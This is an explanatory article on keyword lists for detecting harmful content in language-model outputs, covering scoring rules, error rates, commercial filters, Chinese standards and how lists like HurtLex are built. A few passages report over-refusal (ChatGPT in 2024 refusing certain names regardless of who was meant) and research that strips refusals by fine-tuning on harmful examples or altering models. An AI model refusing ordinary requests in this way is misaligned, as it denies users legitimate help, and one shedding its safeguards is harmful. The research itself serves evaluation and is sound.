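# Keyword and phrase lists for detecting harmful content in the outputs of language models

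## What a harm lexicon is and how it scores a model's output

A harm lexicon is a list of words and phrases that its makers treat as signs of harm, such as hatred, fraud or the exposure of private details. A program flags any text that contains an item on the list. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (Srba, Lenzini and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as it developed on social media, where people compile the lexicon mostly by hand, largely from slurs, and detect hate speech by searching posts for its entries. Researchers and developers now run similar lists over the text that language models write, including the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

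Each word, phrase or pattern in the list is an entry. An output is a hit if the program finds at least one entry in it. Every entry belongs to a category, which is the kind of harm it should indicate. Lists vary widely in their number of entries and categories. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, scored a model's answers with 31 keywords in five categories. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) describes a dictionary for checking apps that run on language models, with 31,783 words in 14 categories, including self-harm, gambling and personal information.

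A category usually has a prose definition, and its entries are someone's attempt to express that definition as searchable strings. The entries can differ noticeably from the definition. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) collects the published definitions of 17 safety taxonomies. The privacy category of Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, covers responses that contain "sensitive, nonpublic personal information". The privacy entries of Akram and colleagues are "stalk", "dox" (to publish someone's private details), "spy", "address" and "track". People use these words when they talk about obtaining personal information, but none of the words is itself personal information.

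### The any-entry rule and its variants

Write L for the set of entries in one category and y for an output. The basic rule is:

flag(y) = 1 if at least one entry of L occurs in y, and 0 otherwise.

*No Language Left Behind* (2022), a report on machine translation for some 200 languages, includes this rule among its toxicity detectors. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) then applied it to translations into 164 languages, counting a sentence as toxic if it contained an entry from the list for its language. The rule also works on several lists at once. *Grounding Toxicity in Real-World Events across Languages* (2024) merged four lexicons and labelled a social media comment toxic if it contained any word from them. Matching rules determine whether an entry "occurs" only as a whole word or also as part of one. The example below matches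 whole phrases and ignores capitals.

Take a privacy list with three entries, "home address", "lives at" and "phone number", and three invented outputs:

- "Marta Quill lives at 9 Tanner Row, second floor, and is usually back by six." The program finds "lives at" and flags the output. This is a correct hit.
- "I can't help you find a stranger's home address, but a mutual friend could pass on a letter." The program finds "home address" and flags this one too. It is a false positive, since the output gives nobody's details away.
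- "Marta Quill has the flat above the bakery on Tanner Row, and the side door doesn't lock." The program finds nothing. This is a miss, and arguably the most dangerous of the three.

The first and third outputs are instances of the harm, while the second only mentions it, and the rule cannot detect the difference. Costa-jussà and colleagues separate strings that are toxic in any context from strings that are toxic only in some contexts, and point out that only the context-dependent strings can produce false positives. Some insults are plausibly toxic in any context. It is hard to think of a privacy entry that is always harmful, since "home address", "lives at" and "phone number" are harmful in some uses and innocent in most.

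Several variants replace the yes-or-no answer with a graded score. Some count matches. Akram and colleagues give an output ten points for each distinct keyword it contains, up to a maximum of 100, so repeating a word adds nothing. Others weight the entries by severity, so that a threat adds more to the score than a rude word. *The Grievance Dictionary* (2020), a lexicon for threatening language, can also weight its entries, but by how well they fit their category rather than by severity. Crowdworkers rated the fit of 20,502 words, and one version of the score averages the ratings of the words that match. The version used in the paper keeps only the 3,643 words with an average rating of 7 or more and divides the number of matches by the length of the text.

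A stricter variant flags an output only if it contains at least two different entries. *No Language Left Behind* tested this alongside the basic rule. On the three outputs above, it would remove both the false positive and the correct hit, because the output with Marta Quill's address contains only one entry.

### How model outputs differ from social media posts

Much of the experience with these lists comes from posts and comments, and it may not carry over to model outputs. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found a marked difference between social media content and users' queries to a chatbot, and toxicity detectors trained on existing datasets did poorly on those queries. The benchmark consists of users' queries, but the model's replies are, if anything, even less like social media posts.

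A model's output is usually longer than a person's message. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbot services had shared publicly. The chatbots' turns averaged 1,115 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the users' turns averaged 135. Under the any-entry rule, every extra sentence is another chance to match an entry by accident. Suppose a harmless stretch of 135 tokens has a 1% chance of containing an entry. An output of 1,115 tokens is about 8.3 such stretches, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one contains an entry is 1 − 0.99^8.3, or roughly 8%. In real text the chance probably grows more slowly, because an answer on one topic keeps using the same vocabulary. But a list that rarely flags harmless short comments can still flag many harmless long answers. Dividing by length,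 as the Grievance Dictionary does, corrects for this, but it also means that one line of somebody's private details in a long and otherwise harmless answer barely changes the score.

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reviews earlier findings that model-generated text is coherent and grammatical, with a narrower vocabulary and less negative emotion than human writing. Good spelling makes matching easier, but a list of insults probably finds fewer matches because the text expresses less negative emotion. Much of what chatbots write is information or advice. Seeking information was the most common kind of request in the conversations that Yan and colleagues collected, at 39.6%, and technical help made up another 12.4%. An answer about avoiding fraud or getting a restraining order has to use the vocabulary of the harm it is meant to prevent.

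A harm lexicon can also match refusals, because a model that declines a request tends to name what it is declining. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) detects refusals with a list of typical phrases, including "potentially harmful" and "could be misused for". It applies the same any-entry rule, counting a response as a refusal if any one pattern matches, and some of its patterns contain words that might well appear in a harm lexicon too. Akram and colleagues list "illegal" as both a harm keyword and a mark of refusal. They calculate that a polite refusal that declines to "address" a request and calls the information "harmful and illegal" scores 30 points, while a dangerous answer that uses none of the 31 keywords scores 0.

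This distorted Akram and colleagues' own experiment. They took three versions of one model, each given different protective training, and trained all three further on harmful examples to see how much safety survived. The versions refused all ten test prompts before this further training, and between two and five afterwards. The average keyword score should have risen, but it fell for two versions and stayed the same for the third, apparently because compliant answers without harm words had replaced refusals full of them. Ten prompts is a very small test, but the scoring rule works the same way on any sample. Akram and colleagues used a different measure of harmful content for their main comparison.

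### Precision, recall, false positive rate and base rate

Evaluating a list requires a set of outputs that people have already labeled harmful or harmless. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 outputs, 100 are harmful. The list flags 150 outputs, 60 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 9,810 | 9,900 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

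Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, and a list flags 150 outputs, 60 of them harmful. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, 60 of 150, or 40%. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the list flags, 60 of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the list flags, 90 of 9,900, or about 0.9%. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful before any filtering, 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

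A detector can have high precision but much lower recall. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) reports a language model with a precision of 94% and a recall of 58.2% on toxic comments, so it was nearly always right when it flagged a comment but missed more than two in five toxic ones. On English comments in *No Language Left Behind*, the two-entry rule raised precision from 62.8% to 88.1% but cut recall from 71.4% to 19.7%.

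A false positive rate of 0.9% sounds excellent, and yet 60% of this list's hits are wrong. Both figures are correct. The harmless outputs outnumber the harmful ones 99 to 1, so a tiny share of the first group is a bigger pile than most of the second. With r for recall, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate:

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The same list's precision varies with the base rate, b. With r and f as they are in the table, precision would be 98.5% if half of all outputs were harmful, 88% if 10% were, and about 6% if 0.1% were.

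So the base rate has to come from the setting where the list will run, and it is hard to estimate. Two automatic toxicity detectors that Yan and colleagues ran on their conversations flagged 1.6% and 3.2% of the chatbots' turns. These figures give only a rough idea of the base rate, because the detectors are imperfect and people had chosen to make the conversations public. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) concludes that even a 5% false positive rate is unacceptable for users' prompts, which are also mostly harmless. In the table above, a 5% rate would mean 495 false alarms, so a list that caught all 100 harmful outputs would have a precision of 17%.

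Many test sets deliberately contain an unrealistic share of harmful items. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared 13 models as content moderators on sets that were about half harmful and half harmless, because a model that flags everything would score well on a test made only of harmful items. It reports a false-alarm rate (the false positive rate) and a miss rate (100% minus recall). Neither rate changes merely because harmful items become rarer, but precision falls, so a precision figure from a balanced test is a poor guide to precision in a deployment where one output in a hundred is harmful.

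Some papers use "false positive rate" for the share of hits that are false, which is 100% minus precision. Costa-jussà and colleagues report a rate of 59.2% for their Simplified Chinese list because 29 of its 49 hits were wrong. They had used the list to search translations of about 473,000 sentences, so the 29 false hits amount to about six per 100,000 sentences. False positive rates from different papers can be compared only if they use the same denominator.

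### Classifiers, guard models and judges

Lexicons are an alternative to trained models for detecting harmful text, and the two are often used together. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score a text as harmful or not, and its user chooses the score above which a text is flagged. A guard model is a language model trained specifically to sort prompts or responses by a list of harm categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) traces this approach to Llama Guard in 2023. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two lexicons, two classifiers and three guard models on the same web sentences. The lexicons returned yes or no, the classifiers returned a number, and the guard models returned a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" with the category of harm. A language-model judge is a general model that rates an output using a written rubric,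 with no special training for the job. The rubric in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) is a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, based on what could happen if a user believed the response or acted on it.

All of these make both kinds of error, and the four measures apply to them unchanged. A judge's scores can also be consistent but wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. A trained model can also still rely on keywords, as a word list does. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a guard model that relies too heavily on them will catch many unsafe prompts but also turn away harmless users.

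## Why word lists are still used

Word lists are still used even though trained detectors exist. Microsoft and Amazon both sell word filters alongside their own classifiers, and Chinese standards bodies expect companies that offer generative AI to keep a keyword library. Apart from regulation, the reasons are practical. A list costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. Its owner can see which word caused a flag and change the list within minutes, and a list can cover a language that has no trained classifier. These advantages do not make a list accurate, so each one justifies only some uses.

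### Word filters in commercial services

Companies that sell access to language models usually offer guardrails, which are filters between the model and its users. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building applications on language models, a customer can write a block list and apply it to users' prompts or to the model's answers. Each entry is either an exact string or a regular expression, a pattern such as "three digits, a hyphen, four digits". If an answer matches an entry, it stops at that point. Microsoft also supplies a ready-made list of English profanity.

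A separate moderation service from Microsoft, Azure AI Content Safety, scores text for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, and customers can add their own word lists. Amazon's equivalent of these lists is a word filter in Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for renting models. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, the filter finds only exact matches in prompts and responses. The only ready-made list in AWS's *GuardrailManagedWords* is for profanity.

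| Service | Maximum number of entries | Maximum length of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 10,000 across all lists | 128 characters |
| Microsoft Foundry | 10,000 per list | 1,000 characters |
| Amazon Bedrock | 10,000 custom entries | three words |

Few customers will need 10,000 entries, but the limit on the length of each entry can matter. "Home address" and "lives at" are short enough for all three services. "Go back where you came from" has six words, so a Bedrock customer would have to shorten it to something like "back where you", which also matches a good deal of harmless advice, such as "you'll be back where you started".

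Microsoft begins the instructions for both of its services by telling customers that the standard filters are enough for most moderation, and recommends block lists for terms specific to the customer's own use. Some of those terms have nothing to do with harm. In its launch post for Bedrock's guardrails, AWS gives competitors' names as an example of what to block. A shop that doesn't want its assistant to discuss a rival needs a reliable way to find the rival's name, which doesn't require a classifier that can interpret tone.

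### Cost and delay

A program needs only the list and a string search to check an output against a word list. Some search algorithms look for every entry in a single pass through the text, so a list of 10,000 entries need not take much longer than a list of 100. A guard model or a language-model judge, by contrast, has to run the whole output through a large neural network. Azure AI Content Safety can be set to return its answer as soon as a block list entry matches, without running the classifiers.

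A word list saves less time and money when the alternative is a small classifier. Perspective API is a toxicity classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has hosted since 2017. It has always been free, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its response time at 100 milliseconds. That is fast enough for many applications, and for them the main advantage of a list is that it doesn't depend on somebody else's server.

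Reviewing the flags also takes time. At a million outputs a day, the hypothetical list in the previous section would produce 15,000 flags, 9,000 of them wrong. Reviewers who spent 30 seconds on each would need 125 hours a day, 75 of them for false alarms. Because matching takes little compute, it makes sense to run a list over everything a model writes, but that is a poor reason to send every hit to a person and a worse reason to block every hit without review.

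### Identical results and the end of Perspective

If neither a list nor its matching program changes, the list will flag the same outputs next year as it does today. Users of a hosted classifier cannot count on this. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers or a log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that in 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing whether language models continue them offensively. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had moved the other way, a net 49% drop in the number of toxic prompts. The new scores also changed the order of 37 language models in a widely used toxicity benchmark, so a model's rank depended partly on when it was tested.

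The company hosting a classifier can also shut it down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that Perspective will stay in service only until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not directly help users migrate. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in another 29. Once the service closes, nobody can rerun those measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which preserve a record of how it behaved but can't be used to score new outputs.

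This is a strong argument for keeping a copy of the detector, but a weaker one for using a list. A researcher who downloads a classifier's weights and keeps the software fixed also has a detector that won't be retrained or withdrawn. Lists can change too when a vendor hosts them. AWS continually updates Bedrock's profanity list, so the same test may get different hits in March and June. Users who are losing Perspective aren't necessarily going back to lists. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, the suggested replacement is a language model that sorts posts.

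A frozen word list gives the same results on every run, including the same errors, such as missing new slurs. Hartmann and colleagues accept that changing slurs and coded language were a good reason for Jigsaw to update its model, but they object that the company did not announce the update.

### Explanations and quick corrections

A list flags an output because the output contains a particular string, which anyone can check. AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord* shows that Bedrock returns the matched word with its result. Azure AI Content Safety returns the matched entry and the name of the list. But in Microsoft's sample Foundry response for a blocked answer, only the list's name appears, so a customer with one long list would still have to search it for the matching entry.

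A word list is easier to inspect and correct than a trained classifier such as Jigsaw's Perspective. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because they named an identity. Outside researchers could measure such biases but couldn't trace their cause, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training data or how. A list that includes "gay" makes the same mistake, but a reader can find the entry and delete it.

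A company can use the matched word to tell a user why the filter stopped an answer, or to find a bad entry in the list, but it can't treat the word as proof that the answer was harmful. In one of Microsoft's examples, a program checks the sentence "I want to beat you till you bleed" against a list of violent words that contains "bleed". The program correctly flags the sentence, but if "bleed" were replaced with "cry", the sentence would still be a threat and the program would no longer find a match. The list would also match a harmless answer about gums that bleed when you brush them.

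Word lists are quick to update. On both Microsoft services, adding or deleting an entry usually takes effect in about five minutes. A tutorial from the software company Mozilla.ai, *Custom Blocklists with Azure Content Safety*, uses a blocklist for the slang of Generation Alpha, the children now reaching their teens, whose vocabulary is likely to be newer than a classifier's training data. Teaching a classifier the same words would require collecting labelled examples, retraining it and testing it again.

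That speed is most useful in an emergency, such as when a model has begun repeating a particular person's phone number and someone needs to stop it the same day. There may be no comparably fast way to update a classifier. Developers can update a language-model judge just as fast by adding a sentence to its rubric, and that sentence can describe a whole kind of output instead of one string. However, it may also change the judge's verdicts on unrelated outputs, which a new list entry cannot do. The risk with a list entry written in five minutes is that nobody has tested it on harmless text, and a common word added in a hurry can block thousands of good answers before anyone notices.

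### Languages without a classifier

A few speakers who know which words are offensive can write a word list for their language, whereas training a classifier takes thousands of labelled texts in that language, or at least in related ones. This is why Toxicity-200, the set of word lists used in the translation studies in the previous section, could cover about 200 languages, while Perspective covered 18 after nearly a decade with Google's backing. The product page for Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety advertises support for more than 100 languages, but Microsoft trained and tested the underlying moderation models on eight.

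A list available in a given language may still be inaccurate. More than half of the Simplified Chinese list's hits were wrong, even though Chinese is widely spoken. Where developers have no other tool, a list still lets them compare models or find possibly harmful outputs for a native speaker to read. But finding few hits doesn't justify reporting that a model is safe in that language.

The argument is also becoming somewhat weaker, because general language models can now rate text in many languages that have no dedicated classifier. Given the low recall in the study of Balkan languages, though, a list could still be useful as a second check. In languages with very little written text, where language models are also likely to be weak, a list may remain the only option for a while.

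### Keyword libraries in Chinese standards

In China, a company may need a keyword library whether or not it finds one useful. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets a minimum of 10,000 keywords and an update at least once a week. The library has to cover 17 of the 31 safety risks listed in the document. Eight of the 17, such as incitement to subvert state power, ethnic hatred and pornography, need at least 200 keywords each. The other nine are kinds of discrimination and need at least 100 each. These quotas add up to 2,500 keywords, so a provider can distribute the remaining 7,500 as it likes.

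A provider is required ("shall") to cover the 17 risks, but is only advised ("should") to meet the total and the quotas and to make the weekly update. Under the assessment rules in the same document, failing to meet a "should" provision does not affect the overall result.

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration jointly issued GB/T 45654, the national standard that followed, which took effect on November 1, 2025. SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the same numbers but moves them from the main text to an appendix labeled "for reference". A companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652, took effect on the same day. Its draft, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), included the 10,000 minimum in a normative appendix, which forms part of the requirements. The final text, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification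 for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), has no such appendix and no minimum. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert still gives the figure in its summary of the adopted standard, apparently from the draft.

| Document | Place of the keyword rules | Minimum size | Keywords per risk | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 document, February 2024 | Main text | 10,000 ("should") | 200 or 100 ("should") | Weekly ("should") |
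| GB/T 45652, 2024 draft | Normative appendix | 10,000 ("should") | 200 or 100 ("shall") | Weekly ("should") |
| GB/T 45652, final | Main text | None | None | None |
| GB/T 45654, final | Appendix "for reference" | 10,000 | 200 or 100 | Weekly |

Both final standards are recommended, not mandatory, as the "T" in "GB/T" indicates. Tech Jack Solutions lists GB/T 45654 as recommended, and the catalogue entry *GB/T 45652-2025* lists its companion the same way. A company that wants approval still has good reason to build the 10,000-word library. Providers of public AI services have to file with the authorities, the 2024 document calls for a safety assessment with the filing, and GB/T 45654 is, by its own description, support for filing and registration. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation of SAMR's standard, considers it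 unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

The main text of GB/T 45654 has some firmer wording about keywords. Providers "shall" use keywords, classification models and other means to check what users type. For models that run on a user's own device, they "shall" use keyword libraries or similar technology to review what the model generates, and update the libraries regularly when the device is online. Lists probably suit these devices because they need little computing power, and a phone may be offline and has little to spare for a second model.

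None of these documents sets a keyword quota for privacy. GB/T 45654 lists violations of privacy and of personal information rights among its 31 risks. The keyword library must cover 17 of those risks, but not these two, while the classification models should cover all 31. The final GB/T 45652 makes a similar division for training text. Providers must have keyword libraries, including one for ambiguous terms, and must build a text classifier to identify private and sensitive information. They also need separate tools for each language, such as keyword libraries and classifiers. The drafters evidently wanted more than a word list for privacy, the harm for which naming a violation differs most from committing one.

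A legal or administrative reason to have a list is not evidence that the list works. The keyword provisions set a size and an update interval, but no minimum precision or recall. GB/T 45654 does include a test of outputs, in which at least 90% of a model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions must be free of the 31 risks. Assessors can run one version of this test with keywords, but a worse list may then give the model a better score because it detects fewer harmful answers. To guard against this, the standard includes a second version in which people read the answers, also with a 90% threshold.

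### Jobs that suit a list

Lists work best when the output must not contain a specific string, such as a customer's account number, the code name of an unannounced product or a password that has leaked into training data. Finding these strings requires no interpretation, so a classifier could only add errors. The list's owner has to consider variants, such as an account number with and without spaces, but can write most of them down in advance.

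Known names are nearly as easy to detect with a list. A rival company's name is usually distinctive, and blocking it by mistake does little harm. People's names are harder because different people share them. In 2024, ChatGPT refused to write certain names, apparently because of a hard-coded filter, even when users were asking about someone else with the same name. A list of names is a good way to find outputs that mention a person, but deciding whether an output wrongs that person takes more information.

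Developers can also use lists to choose which of a million outputs a slower classifier or a person should read first. A false positive then leads to a second look instead of a blocked answer, so the list can include words that are usually innocent. Harmful outputs that the list misses are a greater worry, because developers won't learn about them unless someone also reads a random sample of the outputs it didn't flag.

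No word list can distinguish sentences by intent. "I know where you live, so I'll drop the keys off tonight" and "I know where you live, so think carefully before you talk to the police" open with the same phrase, and none of its words is harmful. An entry for "I know where you live" flags both sentences. An entry for "police" flags only the second, but it also flags every answer that tells a frightened user to call the police.

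## Building the list

Building a harm lexicon involves defining the category, collecting candidate entries, discarding the bad ones, labeling the rest and recording where each came from. Even widely used lists contain mistakes from these steps, some of which have distorted published scores of how harmful language models are.

### Defining the category

The definition should describe an act rather than a topic, because a topic covers everything people say about the harm. "Text about stalking, home addresses and personal data" would include news of a data breach and advice on getting a restraining order. "Text that tells the reader where to find a particular private person, or how to contact them" describes an act, so a builder can ask whether a candidate would appear in a sentence that commits the violation. "Lives at" passes this test, but "stalk" fails because someone publishing a stranger's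 address doesn't need the word.

The definition of toxicity behind Toxicity-200 covers both acts and topics. It includes profanity, bullying, pornographic terms and some hate speech, but also body parts associated with sex, even when the word isn't vulgar. *No Language Left Behind* acknowledges that the lists will match Wikipedia pages on biology and health. Such matches matter less for the lists' original purpose, which was to find toxic words that a translation had added to a harmless source text. In a chatbot that answers health questions, the same entries would often flag good answers.

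A narrow definition also makes pruning easier. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) built hate speech lists for English, French and Greek around the United Nations' definition, which covers attacks on people for their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity, but not general insults. The team collected terms labelled derogatory or offensive in Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary, and dropped those that don't demean a particular group. They kept 3,904 of 11,310 English terms, 1,644 of 3,749 French terms and 288 of 965 Greek terms.

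Experts filtered the Greek terms by hand. For English and French, the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 did most of the filtering, and two legal professionals reviewed a tenth of the entries it kept. They were satisfied with more than 90%, and most of the others needed only minor corrections. At an error rate just under 10%, nearly 390 English entries would need some correction. Reading a sample of the rejected terms would also help, since reviewing only the kept entries cannot show whether the model rejected good ones.

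### Collecting candidates

The easiest way to get a list is to reuse an existing one, but this also carries over its errors. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) searched 110 million messages from the social network Parler for terms from an existing collection, the Weaponized Word. The researchers considered revalidating the terms unnecessary because people had compiled them. They did check 1,000 messages, half of which contained a listed term, and GPT-4o rated that half more hateful on average (2.39 against 1.48). So the list is better than chance, but a difference in averages doesn't give its precision, and a minority of very hateful messages could produce much of the gap.

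Dictionaries supply definitions, which help with pruning, but printed ones go out of date quickly. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) took 599 sensitive expressions from sources that include slang dictionaries published in 1990 and 1999, which are too old to contain anything coined on social media.

Experts can also write down the words they think of. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), which examined how 18 studies of bias chose their word lists, found that hand-picked words are often precise but are slow to collect and depend on unbiased authors. Crowdworkers can supply more current associations but also introduce their own stereotypes. A bigger problem is that people forget relevant words. King, Lam and Roberts, in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, conclude that humans "perform exceedingly poorly" at choosing keywords, even though most researchers think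 it is easy. Recognising a relevant word is much easier than recalling it, so experts are probably more useful for judging candidate words than for producing them.

A language model can keep producing candidate terms for a list, but it tends to repeat the same ones. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *&lt;think&gt; So let's replace this phrase with insult... &lt;/think&gt;*, had several models rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones, after altering the models so that they wouldn't refuse. The neutral sentences came from a dataset that pairs them with toxic sentences written by people. The human sentences contained 390 different insults, while each model's versions contained between 293 and 367. One model used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. Unaltered models may also refuse to help. In *What's Taboo for You?*, GPT-4o-mini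 sometimes refused even to paraphrase a very offensive sentence.

These were mostly small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have a wider vocabulary. A narrow vocabulary is also less of a drawback if the list will be used to search model outputs, since the models being checked may often use the same words.

### Words over-represented in harmful text

Developers who have labelled outputs can look for words that are more common in the harmful ones. A standard measure is the log-odds ratio. Let a be the number of harmful outputs that contain the word and b the number that don't, and let c and d be the same counts for harmless outputs. Then:

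log-odds ratio = ln[(a/b) / (c/d)]

A word scores 0 if it is equally common in both groups and above 0 if it is more common in the harmful group. Adding 0.5 to every count avoids division by zero when a word never appears in one group.

Suppose that 100 outputs give away somebody's private details and 100 don't. "Lives at" appears in 20 of the harmful outputs and 2 of the harmless ones, so its score is ln[(20.5/80.5) / (2.5/98.5)], or 2.31. Here it is with two other candidates:

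| Candidate | Harmful outputs with it | Harmless outputs with it | Log-odds ratio | Ratio ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lives at | 20 | 2 | 2.31 | 3.4 |
| Tanner | 5 | 0 | 2.45 | 1.7 |
| address | 40 | 30 | 0.44 | 1.5 |

"Tanner" has the highest ratio, but it comes from five outputs that repeat the address of Marta Quill, an invented person who lives on Tanner Row. It would be useless for finding anyone else's address. Five outputs are also weak evidence. Dividing by the standard error, √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), accounts for this and ranks "lives at" first. "Address" appears in the largest number of harmful outputs but is nearly as common in harmless ones.

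No version of this calculation can separate a harm from its topic. If most of the harmful outputs came from conversations about renting, "landlord" would score well. The remedy is to compare the harmful outputs with harmless ones on the same topic. In *Hurtlex*, Bassignana, Basile and Patti searched about 6,000 Italian tweets for words from HurtLex, a multilingual list of hurtful words. Other researchers had selected the tweets with keywords about immigration and ethnic minorities. Words from the list's category for crime and immoral behaviour appeared in 45% of them, so a comparison with tweets about football, for example, would probably have made those words look like signs of hatred. Within the immigration tweets, though, "terrorism", "thief" and "stealing" were rarer in the more hateful, aggressive or offensive ones, while "bastard" was more common in the more offensive ones.

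### Toxicity-200 and translation by people

Translation is an obvious way to extend a good list to other languages. For Toxicity-200, Meta's researchers assembled a list in English, and professional translators turned it into lists for about 200 languages. Because many toxic words also have innocent meanings, the translators worked from a template that gave each word's part of speech, register (such as slang or formal) and domain (such as slurs or sexual terms), with a pointer to the dictionary definition of the toxic sense. The template included a suggestion to replace any ambiguous translation with a less ambiguous phrase of up to three words. It also had space for inflected forms and a second translator's comments.

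Some insults have no English equivalent, so translators could add about forty items of their own, with explanations. When an English entry has no equivalent in the other language, a conscientious translator may invent one. The team began asking translators to say first whether a direct equivalent existed, and gave them an hour of training.

The finished lists have between 36 and 6,078 entries, with a median of 143. A longer list doesn't necessarily cover more insults. The Czech list has 2,534 entries and the Polish one 2,004, largely because a single word in these languages has many inflected forms.

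The French list had a recall of 63.6% on the comments where the English list reached 71.4%. Average recall was only 22.8% across the languages that Meta's system translated into reasonably well. The test may explain some of the drop, because the comments in other languages were machine translations, and a translation can lose the insult. But one would also expect low recall from lists that started mostly from American English. *No Language Left Behind* warns against assuming that the lists are suitable for moderating content.

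### HurtLex and automatic translation

HurtLex began as an Italian list of more than 1,000 hurtful words that the linguist Tullio De Mauro had compiled for a parliamentary committee on intolerance. The list had 17 categories, including ethnic slurs, animals and professions. Bassignana and colleagues removed duplicates and ten words that belonged to idioms, such as "crocodile" from "crocodile tears". They then looked up the meanings of the remaining 1,072 words in BabelNet, a database that links each meaning to words in many languages.

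Experts sorted the meanings by hand before the automatic translation, because translating every meaning would have filled the list with irrelevant words. "Finocchio", for example, is an Italian insult for a gay man, but it also means fennel and is the name of a station on the Rome metro. With three labels (offensive, neutral and not offensive), two experts agreed on 87.6% of a sample of 200 meanings. The team then split "neutral" in two, to separate words that people use metaphorically as insults from words that are merely negative, such as "criminal". Two other experts used the four labels and agreed on only 61%. An extra label naturally lowers agreement somewhat, but most of the disagreements were about whether a word was insulting at all or just unpleasant.

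BabelNet then supplied words in 53 languages, and nobody checked all of them. For *Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models* (Martinková, Stańczak and Augenstein, 2023), a native speaker read the Czech list and found that only 2,231 of its 3,015 entries (74%) were correct Czech words, though the paper's appendix gives the total as 3,046. The speaker accepted slang, regional words and any inflected form, and the count doesn't show how many of the words are hurtful, so the share of useful entries is probably lower than 74%. *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (Touileb and Nozza, 2022) reports that even a superficial look at the Norwegian list turned up ambiguous and wrong entries, and that some local terms were missing.

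An entry that isn't a word in the language almost never matches anything, so it does little direct damage, but it makes the list look more complete than it is. A real word with the wrong meaning is worse because it produces false hits.

### How list errors change a HONEST score

Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, used HurtLex to measure how often language models complete a sentence with a hurtful word. They combined 28 terms for people, such as "woman" and "boys", with 15 templates such as "The woman dreams of being a …". This gave 420 unfinished sentences in each of six languages. A model supplied its K most likely completions for each sentence, and the HONEST score is the share of all completions that contain a HurtLex word:

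HONEST = Σₜ Σ꜀ h(c) / (|T| × K)

Here t runs over the set T of unfinished sentences, c runs over the K completions of each sentence, and h(c) is 1 if c contains a HurtLex word and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example with two sentences and K = 3, an Italian model completes "L'uomo è un …" (the man is a …) with "cretino" (moron), "medico" (doctor) and "padre" (father). It completes "La donna è una …" (the woman is a …) with the feminine equivalents "cretina", "dottoressa" and "madre". Two of the six completions are insults, one about the man and one about the woman. But the Italian HurtLex contains "cretino" and lacks "cretina", so the score is 1/6 (0.17) instead of 2/6 (0.33), and the model appears to produce insults only about men.

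The missing feminine forms are a flaw, as Nozza and colleagues acknowledge. Derogatory words made up 12.3% of completions for male subjects and 9.2% for female subjects, a difference they attribute to the list. They infer that their scores underestimate the problem, which would follow if the list's only errors were omissions, but some of its entries raise the score. "Gay" counts as a hurtful word, so the completion "he is gay" counts as a hurtful sentence. Nozza and colleagues concede that it isn't necessarily hurtful, but argue that a model shouldn't offer someone's sexual orientation as its first completion of a general sentence. This is a fair criticism, but it concerns stereotyping, and the score counts such completions together with insults.

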